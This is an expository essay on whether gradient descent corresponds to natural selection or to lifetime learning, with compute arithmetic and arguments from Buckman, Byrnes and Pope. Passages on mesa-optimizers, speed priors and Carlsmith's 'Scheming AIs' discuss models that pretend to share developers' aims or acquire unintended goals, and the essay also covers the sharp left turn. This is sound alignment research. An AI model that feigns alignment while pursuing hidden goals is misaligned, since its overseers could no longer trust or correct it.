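# Evolution, lifetime learning and pretraining as different levels of optimization

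## The processes being compared and the costs they pay

Over many generations, natural selection changed the genes that direct the human brain's growth, and experience then changes each brain during a single lifetime. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, is also shaped in two stages. Gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections, first sets the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The text a user supplies then changes what the model does without changing the weights. Researchers disagree about how the stages correspond. Gradient descent may correspond to natural selection, and the model's use of its input to lifetime learning. Alternatively, gradient descent may correspond to lifetime learning, in which case the engineers who wrote the training code play roughly the role of evolution. Some researchers place gradient descent between the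 two, and others doubt that biology offers any match.

Animals evolved under pressure to learn quickly and to think using few resources. Anyone applying this fact to language models has to know whether it bears on training compute (the arithmetic operations used to set a model's weights) or inference compute (the operations used to run the finished model).

### What each process changes

Natural selection changes the make-up of a population. *Natural Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey and leave more long-legged cubs. The proportion of long-legged wolves rises, though no individual wolf's legs grow longer as a result.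 The signal is the number of surviving offspring, a very coarse summary of a whole life. Genes persist across generations, but bodies and whatever their brains had learned do not.

*Within-lifetime learning* changes one brain, largely by altering the connections between its nerve cells. It responds to moment-to-moment signals such as pain, reward and mismatches between what the animal expected and what happened. The resulting memories and skills last until the animal forgets them or dies. The animal does not pass them on through its genes, though other animals may learn a skill by watching it.

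*Gradient descent* changes the weights of a network. It needs a measure of error, the loss *L*, and for each weight it calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. The list of these rates is the gradient, ∇*L*. Each step then applies the rule

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights together and η for the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight *w* and the loss (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 1 the gradient is −4, so a step with η = 0.1 moves *w* to 1.4, closer to the best value of 3. Training a real model repeats this for billions of weights at once, each time on a fresh sample of data. The sample leaves no trace except in the new weights.

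*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of a language model's training. At each point in a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Every token in the text therefore provides a training signal. Later stages of training start from the resulting weights.

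*Reinforcement learning* (RL) usually follows pretraining. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like pretraining, RL normally uses gradient steps, but its training signal may be one number for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

*In-context learning* does not change a model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, and typically put between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task into its input before asking it to complete another. On a task such as removing stray symbols from a word, the model did better as the number of examples grew. The model adapts only to the text in its input, and the adaptation disappears when that text is removed. Because the weights stay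 frozen, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) denies that a deployed model learns in the usual machine-learning sense. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one it had already met in training. The distinction matters here because only learning a new task looks much like what an animal does when it learns something new.

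### Outer and inner loops

Many arguments about these processes use the terms inner loop and outer loop. The inner loop learns, and the outer loop, which contains it, adjusts the inner loop's starting point or learning rules. Suppose a network has to read many people's handwriting, with only a few samples from each person. In the inner loop, gradient descent trains the network on one person's samples. The outer loop then resets the network and moves its starting weights a little, so that training on the next person will take fewer steps. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* compares the inner loop of such a system to a lifetime and the outer loop to a succession of generations.

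In that example, gradient descent runs the inner loop. Brown and colleagues apply the same terms one level down, calling pretraining the outer loop and in-context learning the inner loop, so gradient descent runs the outer loop. Both usages are correct because "outer" and "inner" describe a relation between two processes. Gradient descent is therefore not necessarily the counterpart of evolution just because it is the outer loop of a language model.

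*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that the inner loop can differ from the outer one in its learning rate and updating procedure, and can have biases that the outer one lacks.

Some writers use "inner" and "outer" more loosely. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes describes a program that learns to play Pac-Man as an outer algorithm (the training procedure) that edits an inner algorithm (the player). The finished player need not learn anything while it plays, so it can be an inner algorithm in Byrnes's sense without being an inner loop in the narrower sense, which requires a second learning process.

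### The arithmetic of training and running a model

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimates of compute for a dense model, one that uses all of its *N* weights on every token. An appendix to *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, sets out the derivation. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or about 2*N* per token. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, 4*N*, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer. Training therefore takes about 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* for *D* tokens. Running the finished model takes only the forward pass, about 2*N* operations per token.

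For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens:

- training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations;
- running takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token;
- the total spent on running equals the total spent on training after 6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 2 × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10¹³ tokens, or 30 trillion.

The last figure doesn't depend on the model's size. Running the model takes 2*N* operations per token, a third of the 6*N* that training takes, so the two totals are always equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A service that handled 100 billion tokens a day would reach that point, 30 trillion tokens in this case, in 300 days.

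These are approximations, and they become less accurate for long inputs. A model also spends operations on relating each token to the others in its input, and Kaplan and colleagues leave these out of the estimate because they were a small fraction of the total in the models they studied. By their formula, the omitted operations equal about 1.4% of the estimate for a model of GPT-3's dimensions with an input of 2,048 tokens, and would equal nearly 70% at 100,000 tokens. RL also takes more operations than the estimate counts, because the model must first generate the attempts it learns from, which takes about 2*N* operations per token.

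The model in the example sees 100 tokens for every weight, well above the ratio of about 20 that *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) cites as the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers have a reason to exceed that ratio if they expect heavy use, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) looked for the model of a given quality that needs the least compute for training and use combined. For a model with *N* weights, they estimated this total as 6*N* times the training tokens plus 2*N* times the tokens processed in use. They calculate that if a developer expects a 13-billion-weight model to process 2 trillion tokens in use, a 7-billion-weight model trained on more data would match its quality with 17% less total compute. The compute a model is expected to need in use thus affects its design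 through the developer's choice of *N*, which is made before the gradient steps begin.

### Three costs that animals pay

Biology has no single quantity that corresponds to compute. Three kinds of cost matter for the comparison, and they fall in different places.

**Search cost** is the number of generations, births and deaths that evolution's search takes. J. B. S. Haldane estimated it in 1957. For a better gene variant to replace an older one, carriers of the older variant must die, or fail to have offspring, more often than they would with the better one. Haldane called these extra losses selective deaths. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reviews his calculation, in which each replacement takes selective deaths equal to about 20 to 30 times the population size, or 200,000 to 300,000 in a population of 10,000, spread over many generations. The total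 hardly depends on how good the new variant is, because a smaller advantage causes fewer selective deaths per generation but takes more generations to prevail. Haldane also guessed that no more than a tenth of all deaths could be selective, which would limit evolution to about one replacement every 300 generations. That guess looks too low. The 2025 paper estimates the share from data on 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, and finds it much higher in all eight growing conditions, though the plants were not living in the wild.

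**Learning cost** is the energy and time an individual animal uses to become competent, plus the risk of dying while still unskilled. *Monkeys who experience more feeding competition utilize social information* reports that primates, elephants and whales spend around a fifth of their lives in childhood, and describes learning alone as often risky and costly. Young birds die at high rates after they leave the nest. Inexperience is probably only part of the reason, since *Learning on the job?*, a study of gulls on their first migration, also lists physical immaturity.

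**Running cost** is the energy and time an animal takes to use its brain. For example, a hare that works out the best escape route a second too late gets caught.

A language model with frozen weights is trained before it is run, so the compute used for each can be counted separately. An animal's brain keeps learning while it is in use, as Byrnes stresses in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, and the same food fuels both. In the animals that supply the evidence, the energy used for learning is therefore hard to separate from the energy used to run the brain.

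### When a cost becomes a pressure

An animal or a model can incur a cost without any pressure to reduce it. Cost pressure, the tendency of an optimizer to favour candidates with lower costs, exists only if the cost differs between the candidates the optimizer compares and a higher cost makes a candidate score worse by enough to affect the outcome.

During training, a dense model with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations per token whatever values its weights take, so the number of operations doesn't favor one set of weights over another.

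A cost can also differ between candidates by too little for selection to act on. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, write the fitness of a cell with a new trait as 1 − *C* + *s*, where *C* is the share of the cell's energy budget that the trait uses and *s* is the benefit it brings. Chance also moves gene frequencies up and down, more strongly in small populations, so selection cannot reliably act on a fitness difference smaller than about 1/*N*ₑ. Here *N*ₑ is the effective population size, which is usually far below the number of living individuals. In baker's yeast, an extra, useless copy of a typical gene uses about 0.005% of the cell's energy budget, and yeast populations are large enough for selection to oppose it. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, an extra copy of many genes uses too little energy, relative to the effects of chance, for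 selection to oppose it, though the worm still spends that energy.

Learning cost can pass both parts of the test. Grimmer models a childhood in which every failure carries some chance of death, so that the logarithm of fitness is a sum over the whole course of learning:

log *F* = *L*(θ₀) + *L*(θ₁) + *L*(θ₂) + …

Here *L* is the logarithm of the chance of surviving a given stage with the skill acquired so far, so it is a score to maximize, not an error to minimize. Suppose two kinds of animal start with a 90% chance of surviving a stage and improve to 99%, one by the second of three stages and the other only by the third. Over the three stages, 88% of the fast learners survive, compared with 80% of the slow ones. Selection therefore favours the fast learners, although a rule that scored only final skill would rate both equally.

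Evolution may have produced a brain that uses few resources without selecting for low resource use. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2008) discusses a toy that sorts marbles by shape. If all the round marbles happen to be red, the toy delivers red marbles, but it selects them for being round. The brain's low resource use may likewise have accompanied some other trait that evolution selected for, so it is weaker evidence of selection for efficiency than it seems.

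Pressure to use less computation matters to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because it could affect which kinds of reasoning and which goals training produces. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask when a trained model will search for plans that serve some goal, and call such a model a mesa-optimizer. They argue that a penalty on computation time should make mesa-optimizers less likely, since ready-made rules of thumb run faster than a search. Where a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the same penalty could make its goal worse by favouring a stand-in that is easier to compute than the goal training was meant to instil. For example, people avoid pain for its own sake, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed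 toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A model that only pretends to share its developers' aims also has to spend computation on the pretence, and *Deception I ain't got time for that* considers whether a speed prior, a bias in training towards programs that compute less, could select against such deception. The extra computation may be tiny, however. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith supposes that the decision to pretend takes ten steps of reasoning out of 10,000, or 0.1% of the available computation. He thinks a difference of that size could easily be lost in the noise of training, much as the slight disadvantage of carrying a spare gene is in a small population.

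## The case that gradient descent corresponds to natural selection

Engineers often remark that gradient descent, which they call learning, is unlike human learning. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman argues that gradient descent should be compared with human evolution instead, and in-context learning with human learning. The essay is undated but probably appeared after July 2024, since an archive page of Buckman's blog, *As Clay Awakens*, lists posts up to at least that month and doesn't include the essay.

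### Buckman's argument

Buckman starts from four differences between training a network and human learning. Developers train a model first and use it afterwards, while people learn as they go. Pretraining uses several orders of magnitude more text than a person of similar fluency ever encounters. Teaching a network another skill by gradient descent takes a large dataset or extensive trial and error, while a person may need only an explanation or a few examples. Training on the new skill can also severely damage an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, whereas human skills tend to fade slowly.

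Comparing pretraining with evolution instead of human learning reduces these differences. Lifetime learning then corresponds to inference. Evolution took billions of years to compress the experience of countless ancestors into DNA, and pretraining compresses a huge body of human writing into weights. Both absorb new information slowly. An individual brain learns in real time on modest energy. A trained model likewise processes a stream of tokens on fairly few chips and picks up new skills from examples in its input. Buckman adds that evolution and gradient descent both proceed by small local improvements, and that under certain assumptions evolution's average step follows the gradient of fitness.

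Comparing pretraining to evolution answers a common complaint that neural networks need far more data than people do. A two-year-old can recognize dogs after meeting two of them, while a network that starts from random weights may need thousands of pictures. But the child starts with a visual system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, in animals that often died if they failed to recognize a predator. A fairer comparison would pretrain the network first and count only the examples it needs afterwards. This argument is about the role each process plays, so it doesn't require gradient descent and natural selection to work in the same way.

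Brown and colleagues report that adapting a pretrained model to one task by further gradient steps typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They tested GPT-3 with its weights frozen instead. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it answered 64.3% of the questions correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat models that were trained further for the test and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. Examples helped less on some other tasks, and GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

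Forgetting is the weakest part of the argument. Evolution certainly loses working traits. Fish that colonize dark caves lose their eyes over many generations, and an ancestor of humans lost the ability to make vitamin C. Such losses happen when selection stops preserving a trait and damaging mutations build up, or when the trait does more harm than good to survival and reproduction. A network forgets because training on a new task changes weights that an old task also relied on, and one short training run can be enough. Buckman gives no example of evolutionary forgetting, and the two processes may be alike only in their outcome.

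### One document as one lifetime

The match between the phases is also imperfect. Training finishes before a developer releases a model, but evolution continues alongside learning. Animals learn in every generation, and selection acts on how well they survive and reproduce as a result.

Pretraining has a similar arrangement. Brown and colleagues describe in-context learning as happening while the model processes each sequence of text. As the model reads a training document, it can adapt to what it has read so far, and its weights change only afterwards. Some documents repeat a small task, such as a run of sums, which gives the model something to adapt to. One document then corresponds to one life, and pretraining to a long succession of lives.

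The loss also favours models that adapt quickly, because it is summed over every token in the document, including those before the model has recognised a pattern. Suppose ten tokens follow a pattern, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 before it recognises the pattern and 0.9 afterwards. A model that needs two tokens to recognise it has a total loss of 2.2, and one that needs six has 4.6. Gradient descent therefore pushes the weights towards faster learning from context, much as the risky childhood in Grimmer's model favours animals that learn faster. However, this pressure acts on the number of tokens the model needs, not on the operations it performs for each token, which are the same in both cases.

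If documents are like lifetimes, the evidence that animals evolved to learn quickly is relevant to what a model does with its input during inference, even though the pressure to learn quickly acts during training.

### Evolution as a model for mesa-optimization

Alignment researchers have also compared training with evolution to explain how a system could acquire a goal that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as an optimizer that selects organisms, to a first approximation, for reproductive success. Most organisms, including plants, follow rules of thumb that evolution has settled. Humans also plan, but they seldom plan for the spread of their genes, and some decide to have no children. In the paper's terms, evolution is the *base optimizer* and the human brain is a *mesa-optimizer*, whose goal differs from the standard by which evolution selected it. Gradient descent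 could likewise produce a model that plans for something other than a low loss. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it won't survive intense scrutiny.

The paper's main argument for expecting mesa-optimizers can stand without the analogy. Suppose a system will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training can apply *P* bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Producing a model that can apply *x* bits of search for itself, in whatever situation it meets, uses up *f*(*x*) of those bits, and training has to spread the remainder over all *N* situations. The total applied to each is

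(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, if *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best value of *x* with 10 kinds of situation is 5, and the model's own search supplies about 0.5% of the total. With 100 kinds, the best value is 50 and the share rises to 40%. A more varied environment therefore favors producing something that can work out its own answers. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the formula rests on questionable simplifications, but they see the same pattern in nature. Evolution has to spread its optimization over everything a plant may encounter, so the plant's rules stay simple, while an animal with a nervous system can respond to the details of its surroundings.

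They expected the outcome to depend partly on where developers use compute. Many models in 2019 used vastly more compute in training than in a run of the finished model, which favoured working out the answers during training. The ability to store intermediate results and return to them would favour search. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, now have a version of this ability. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 126 layers, performs at most about 500 operations in sequence for each token. To reason for longer, it has to write tokens and read them back.

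In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also use evolution to argue that training for a result doesn't determine what goals the trained system will have. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they use contraception and sweeten their food with sucralose, which has almost no calories. This would have been hard to foresee by watching early humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goals of a highly capable AI to be similarly hard to predict from its training.

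Their supplement gives as much attention to the differences between the two. Everything natural selection built had to be encoded in a small genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly and can store far more patterns. Natural selection also strongly favours simple solutions, and a few genes that made people genuine friends were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store many patterns of friendly conversation, so it need not produce friendship. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, suggests that early humans used their own brains as templates for predicting others, which may be why people wince at someone else's pain. A network has no humanlike brain to reuse in this way when training begins.

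Yudkowsky and Soares draw discouraging conclusions from both the similarities and the differences between gradient descent and natural selection. These conclusions are compatible, but evolution supports only the narrower claim that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. The claim that gradient descent is less likely than evolution to produce kindness needs separate evidence about neural networks. The supplement itself advises against broad biological analogies.

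*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training a model for a particular task resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A breeder, like a developer, chooses a goal in advance and can change course if the results are bad. People therefore have more control over the outcome than they would under natural selection, but the analogy still compares gradient descent to a form of selection.

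A reader can accept these arguments about the goals of mesa-optimizers and still doubt the other half of Buckman's comparison, that in-context learning corresponds to a child's learning. A chess program that searches through possible moves counts as an optimizer even if it learns nothing while it plays. Steven Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), places Yudkowsky and Soares near a school of thought that gives lifetime learning a smaller part in shaping the mind, as the psychologist Steven Pinker does.

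### Experiments on networks that learn with fixed weights

Buckman's comparison requires gradient descent to produce something that learns, as evolution produced brains that learn. Gradient descent can do this in small networks. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries a pattern of activity forward from each step to the next. On each trial the network chose left or right, and each choice had a hidden probability of giving a reward. The network received its previous choice and reward as input, and the probabilities changed from one episode to the next. After training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the network new problems.

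The network tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the task. Its weights were frozen, so the learning could only have taken place in its activity. The procedure also suited the problems the network had trained on. If the two reward probabilities had always added up to 1 in training, so that going unrewarded on the left was evidence for the right, the network found the better side sooner.

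In another test, the reward probabilities held steady for a time and then fluctuated. The network revised its choices faster during the unstable periods, as people do. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights. About 37% of its units tracked how unstable the rewards were, and when the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked this most closely, the network learned more slowly. Training in tiny steps had thus produced a network that learned in large steps and adjusted their size to how unstable the rewards were.

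Buckman's argument needs the inner learner, but Wang and colleagues did not match the outer process with evolution. In their theory, dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain, gradually changes the connections in an animal's prefrontal cortex over many tasks, and activity in that region then handles the fast learning within each task. Both processes occur within one lifetime. The experiment therefore shows that a slow learning process can create a fast one, but it does not establish what the slow one corresponds to in biology.

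Language models use a different design, the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets the processing of one token draw on others. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with an influential way to study how transformers learn in context. Each input sequence contains pairs of numbers produced by an unknown function, and the network has to predict the output for a new number. Because the function changes from one sequence to the next, the network can't store the answer in its weights.

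Von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, worked out how attention could solve such problems. Take *n* examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a rule *y* = *wx* that starts at *w* = 0, with the loss (1/2*n*) Σ(*w*xᵢ − yᵢ)². One gradient step of size η gives *w* = (η/*n*) Σyᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input *x* is

(η/*n*) Σyᵢ(xᵢ*x*).

A simplified attention layer can compute this sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one, uses the products to weight the earlier outputs, and adds the results. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.4, the step gives *w* = 2, so the prediction for *x* = 3 is 6, which fits the pattern. The network's own weights don't change. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers made only of attention layers on simple regression tasks and found strong evidence that training produces this arrangement. Deeper networks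 learned an accelerated version of gradient descent.

Other researchers dispute which algorithm the networks learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues for a method that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, and so needs fewer steps than gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes kernel gradient descent for classification, in which examples more similar to the new case count for more. Reading order also matters because a language model reads from left to right, so an early example can't draw on a later one. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), an analysis of transformers under this restriction found that the construction takes gradient steps that never shrink, which may prevent it from reaching the best solution.

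Buckman's comparison needs only some procedure that improves with experience, so the choice of algorithm matters little. It matters more whether large language models, which train on ordinary text rather than streams of regression problems, acquire such a procedure. *Beyond the Black Box* treats the mechanism as an open question, and *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* disputes the popular idea that GPT models perform gradient descent on their own activity as it passes from layer to layer.

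In-context learning might also be closer to recognition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a model as having acquired a set of concepts in pretraining, among which the input selects. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a concept *c* given an input *x* is

*p*(*c* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*x* | *c*) *p*(*c*).

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a text is a list of opposites, and each example in the text is four times as likely if the text is such a list as if it isn't. After three examples the probability that it is a list of opposites is 39%, and after five it is 91%. The model's performance would improve quickly, as if it were learning about opposites, although it had already learned about them in pretraining.

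The two accounts can overlap. When a network infers which of infinitely many straight lines produced a set of points, it selects from a family it was trained on, but it also learns something about this particular line that its weights didn't contain. Animals, too, can learn only what their brains can represent. The comparison with lifetime learning is strongest when the range of possibilities is wide. *Belief Dynamics* counts learning an unfamiliar language from the input as in-context learning, and that would be hard to explain as selecting one ready-made concept.

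*Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning broadly enough to include a model of any design that adapts to and learns from its context. Wang and colleagues' network would qualify, and arguably so would a brain that learned only through changes in its activity. But brains also learn by changing their connections, which a model with frozen weights cannot do.

### Prior knowledge and lasting memory

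Buckman concedes that a language model begins a conversation with abilities that no newborn has, and suggests that training may store more information in weights than biology stores in DNA. The gap is partly a matter of degree, because natural selection can evidently supply a good deal of skill in advance. A foal, for example, can stand and walk within hours of birth.

A more serious difficulty is that pretraining gives a model knowledge that people have to learn after birth, such as the meanings of English words and the names of capital cities. GPT-3 scored 64.3% on trivia questions without any examples in its prompt, and adding examples raised the score by only 6.9 percentage points. Trivia is an extreme case, because the answer to one question seldom reveals the answer to another, but much of what people do with language also depends on facts and vocabulary. Pretraining therefore seems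 to correspond partly to learning in childhood as well as to evolution.

A further objection is that in-context learning leaves no lasting change. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls it "ephemeral and memoryless" and adds that limited input length restricts how far a model can adapt. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* compares the language models of 2024 to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their earlier lives but not what someone told them yesterday.

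This objection is only partly a problem for Buckman's comparison. Animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes either, so if a conversation corresponds to a whole life, we should expect everything learned in it to be lost at the end. But a violinist's practice changes the connections in the brain, and the skill remains long after the lessons end. A model can use what it has learned in context only while it still has access to the relevant text or some record of it. Developers can save notes from one session and supply them in the next, much as a person with amnesia might rely on a diary.

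A model that kept updating its weights while in use could form lasting memories. The same 2026 paper describes this as continual learning, in which training updates the weights on one new dataset after another, and notes that it brings back the risk of catastrophic forgetting, which in-context learning avoids. The updates would normally be gradient steps, so gradient descent would produce lasting learning during the model's working life, a role that Buckman's comparison gives to in-context learning. The comparison therefore suits models that developers freeze before release better than models that keep training in use.

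## The case that gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks lifetime learning is the right comparison for training in general, not only for training that continues after a model's release. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he uses a program that learns to play Pac-Man to explain which parts of training and lifetime learning correspond.

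| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |

The table omits evolution because engineers fill its role, writing the code much as evolution produced the genome. Their code sets the layout of the network, the rule for changing its weights and what counts as a good score, but not how to dodge a ghost, which the player has to learn by playing. Byrnes thinks the genome likewise specifies a brain that can learn, together with drives such as hunger and pain, and leaves nearly all knowledge to be learned from experience. On this view, evidence about how much computation animals need to learn is also evidence about how much compute training needs.

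Developers also run automated searches for good settings, such as the size of the gradient step. Byrnes agrees that these searches play a role like evolution's, but he considers it a small one because people design and understand the rest of the learning algorithm.

### Three conditions for the comparison with evolution

Byrnes's target is a forecast about how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He argues that the development of AGI would resemble evolution only if three things were true together:

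- People write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches for an inner algorithm, the trained model.
- The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so that people look at the result and can't tell how it learns.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself. People who hear a hard question don't have to wait for their descendants to evolve an answer.

Byrnes finds it plausible that AGI will meet two of these conditions. People might design a learning algorithm and let an automated search adjust a few of its settings. Or the outer algorithm might keep running while the system works, which is how he sees human thought. Someone who spends ten minutes on a problem changes their brain in the first five minutes and relies on those changes in the next five.

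He doubts that all three will hold, for several reasons. Automated search works best for designing things that are complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and are slow to test. If each candidate needs a year to learn about the world from scratch, testing them one after another for ten years yields ten results, far too few to invent a new kind of learning. Programmers would instead study each result and rewrite the code themselves.

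The writer Gwern Branwen objected that automated searches had already found learning algorithms, citing 2021 work in which Co-Reyes and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find temporal-difference learning, a standard method in RL. Byrnes replied that the search had only filled in one formula inside a large body of human-written code, and that the researchers had deliberately made the search space broad enough to include methods they already knew.

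Byrnes also doubts that developers would use two different algorithms to build up a model's understanding of the world. A model that starts work with broad knowledge and can extend it indefinitely needs both gradient descent during training and a learning procedure of its own afterwards. Training might never produce that procedure. For example, a model that already knows biology has little need to learn from a biology textbook to answer questions on it.

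His last reason is the compute a learned algorithm would need at inference. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, so a learned procedure that needs to sort a list has to do it through matrix multiplication. Byrnes guesses that this would be far slower than ordinary code, possibly by orders of magnitude. One reader replied that developers can choose network designs that suit their chips, and guessed that the slowdown would be well under a factor of ten for almost any useful algorithm.

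### The exception for GPT-3

Byrnes later added a note acknowledging that GPT-3 was a partial exception to his rule. An automated search had produced a model that, in a sense, learned things in its earlier layers and applied them in later ones. He did not think it could keep extending its knowledge without further gradient steps, if only because it could process only a limited amount of text at once.

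In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes gave a deeper reason. He compared a model's weights to synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and its activity while reading to the brain's moment-to-moment activity. People who see a hat made of bananas for the first time understand it at once by combining what they know about hats and bananas, without changing any synapses. But a student of linear algebra has to learn many new concepts that build on one another, and Byrnes doesn't believe anyone could do this through momentary activity alone.

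Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that a model could write what it learned to an external memory. He also argued that GPT-3's use of worked examples already fit Byrnes's description of human thought, since the model's answer depended on what it had just learned from the examples. Byrnes thought that notes would become unmanageable as they piled up, because a long file of notes isn't organized the way an expert's knowledge is. Experienced bicycle mechanics know thousands of connected facts, and the relevant ones come to mind when a chain slips.

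The limit on reading has since eased considerably. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens, a few pages of text, whereas *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes context windows that hold hundreds of pages. Byrnes's worry that knowledge would crowd out learning also looks weaker. Pretraining rewards quick adaptation as well as knowledge, because even a model that knows a great deal has to learn the names of the characters in a new novel from the text itself.

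Current models come closer to meeting all three conditions than GPT-3 did. Gradient descent produced the procedures they use to learn in context, and researchers still disagree about how those procedures work. Whether the models are intelligent by themselves depends on the job. They can answer a question or complete a task with no further gradient steps, but building up expertise over months is harder because what they learn in context doesn't last.

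Byrnes has kept his position on long-term learning. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he argues that if developers made a language model learn continually by repeatedly collecting new data and running gradient descent on it, the learning would come from the code that ran this loop, not from an ability the model had picked up by imitating human text. Such a system would fit his table well. But he also wrote in 2021 that the comparison with evolution might be sound if a trained model could extend its knowledge by itself. Language models now ordinarily do this when the work fits into one context window.

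Newer methods use gradient descent both to prepare the learner, as evolution does, and to learn, as a brain does. One example is TTT-E2E (end-to-end test-time training). During the original training, an outer loop adjusts the model's starting weights so that later gradient steps will work well. The model then takes those steps on the text it is reading, which stores some of the text in its weights. NVIDIA reports promising results on long texts with models of 3 billion weights trained on 164 billion tokens.

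### Pope's argument from discarded learning

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, reaches a similar view by comparing how often each process takes a step. The *sharp left turn* is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that had kept it safe stop working. People who expect one often point out that evolution took millions of years to build the human brain, and that human abilities then advanced rapidly in a small fraction of that time. They argue that gradient descent might likewise create an inner learner that soon outpaces it.

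Pope thinks the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, what one generation learns dies with it, and only a slight change in the genes carries over to the next. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes

2 × 31.5 million × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

for every single step that evolution takes, where 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year. Humans found a way to keep some of this learning by passing it on through culture. If one part in 10,000 survives, culture gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates per generation while evolution gains one. Pope rounds this to 100,000 times faster.

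Of the inputs to Pope's estimate, only the length of a generation is close to a measured quantity. He calls two updates a second conservative, and he assumes the one part in 10,000. He also assumes that an update to a brain adds at least as much information as a generation of selection. The result changes in proportion to each of these guesses. At one update a minute, culture would be only about 1,000 times faster, and at Pope's original rate the advantage would vanish only if less than about one part in a billion survived. His conclusion that culture is faster therefore depends much less on the exact guesses than his figure does. The assumption about information per step is the hardest to check, since a generation of selection can act on many genes across a whole population, while a brain update may record no more than where someone left a spear.

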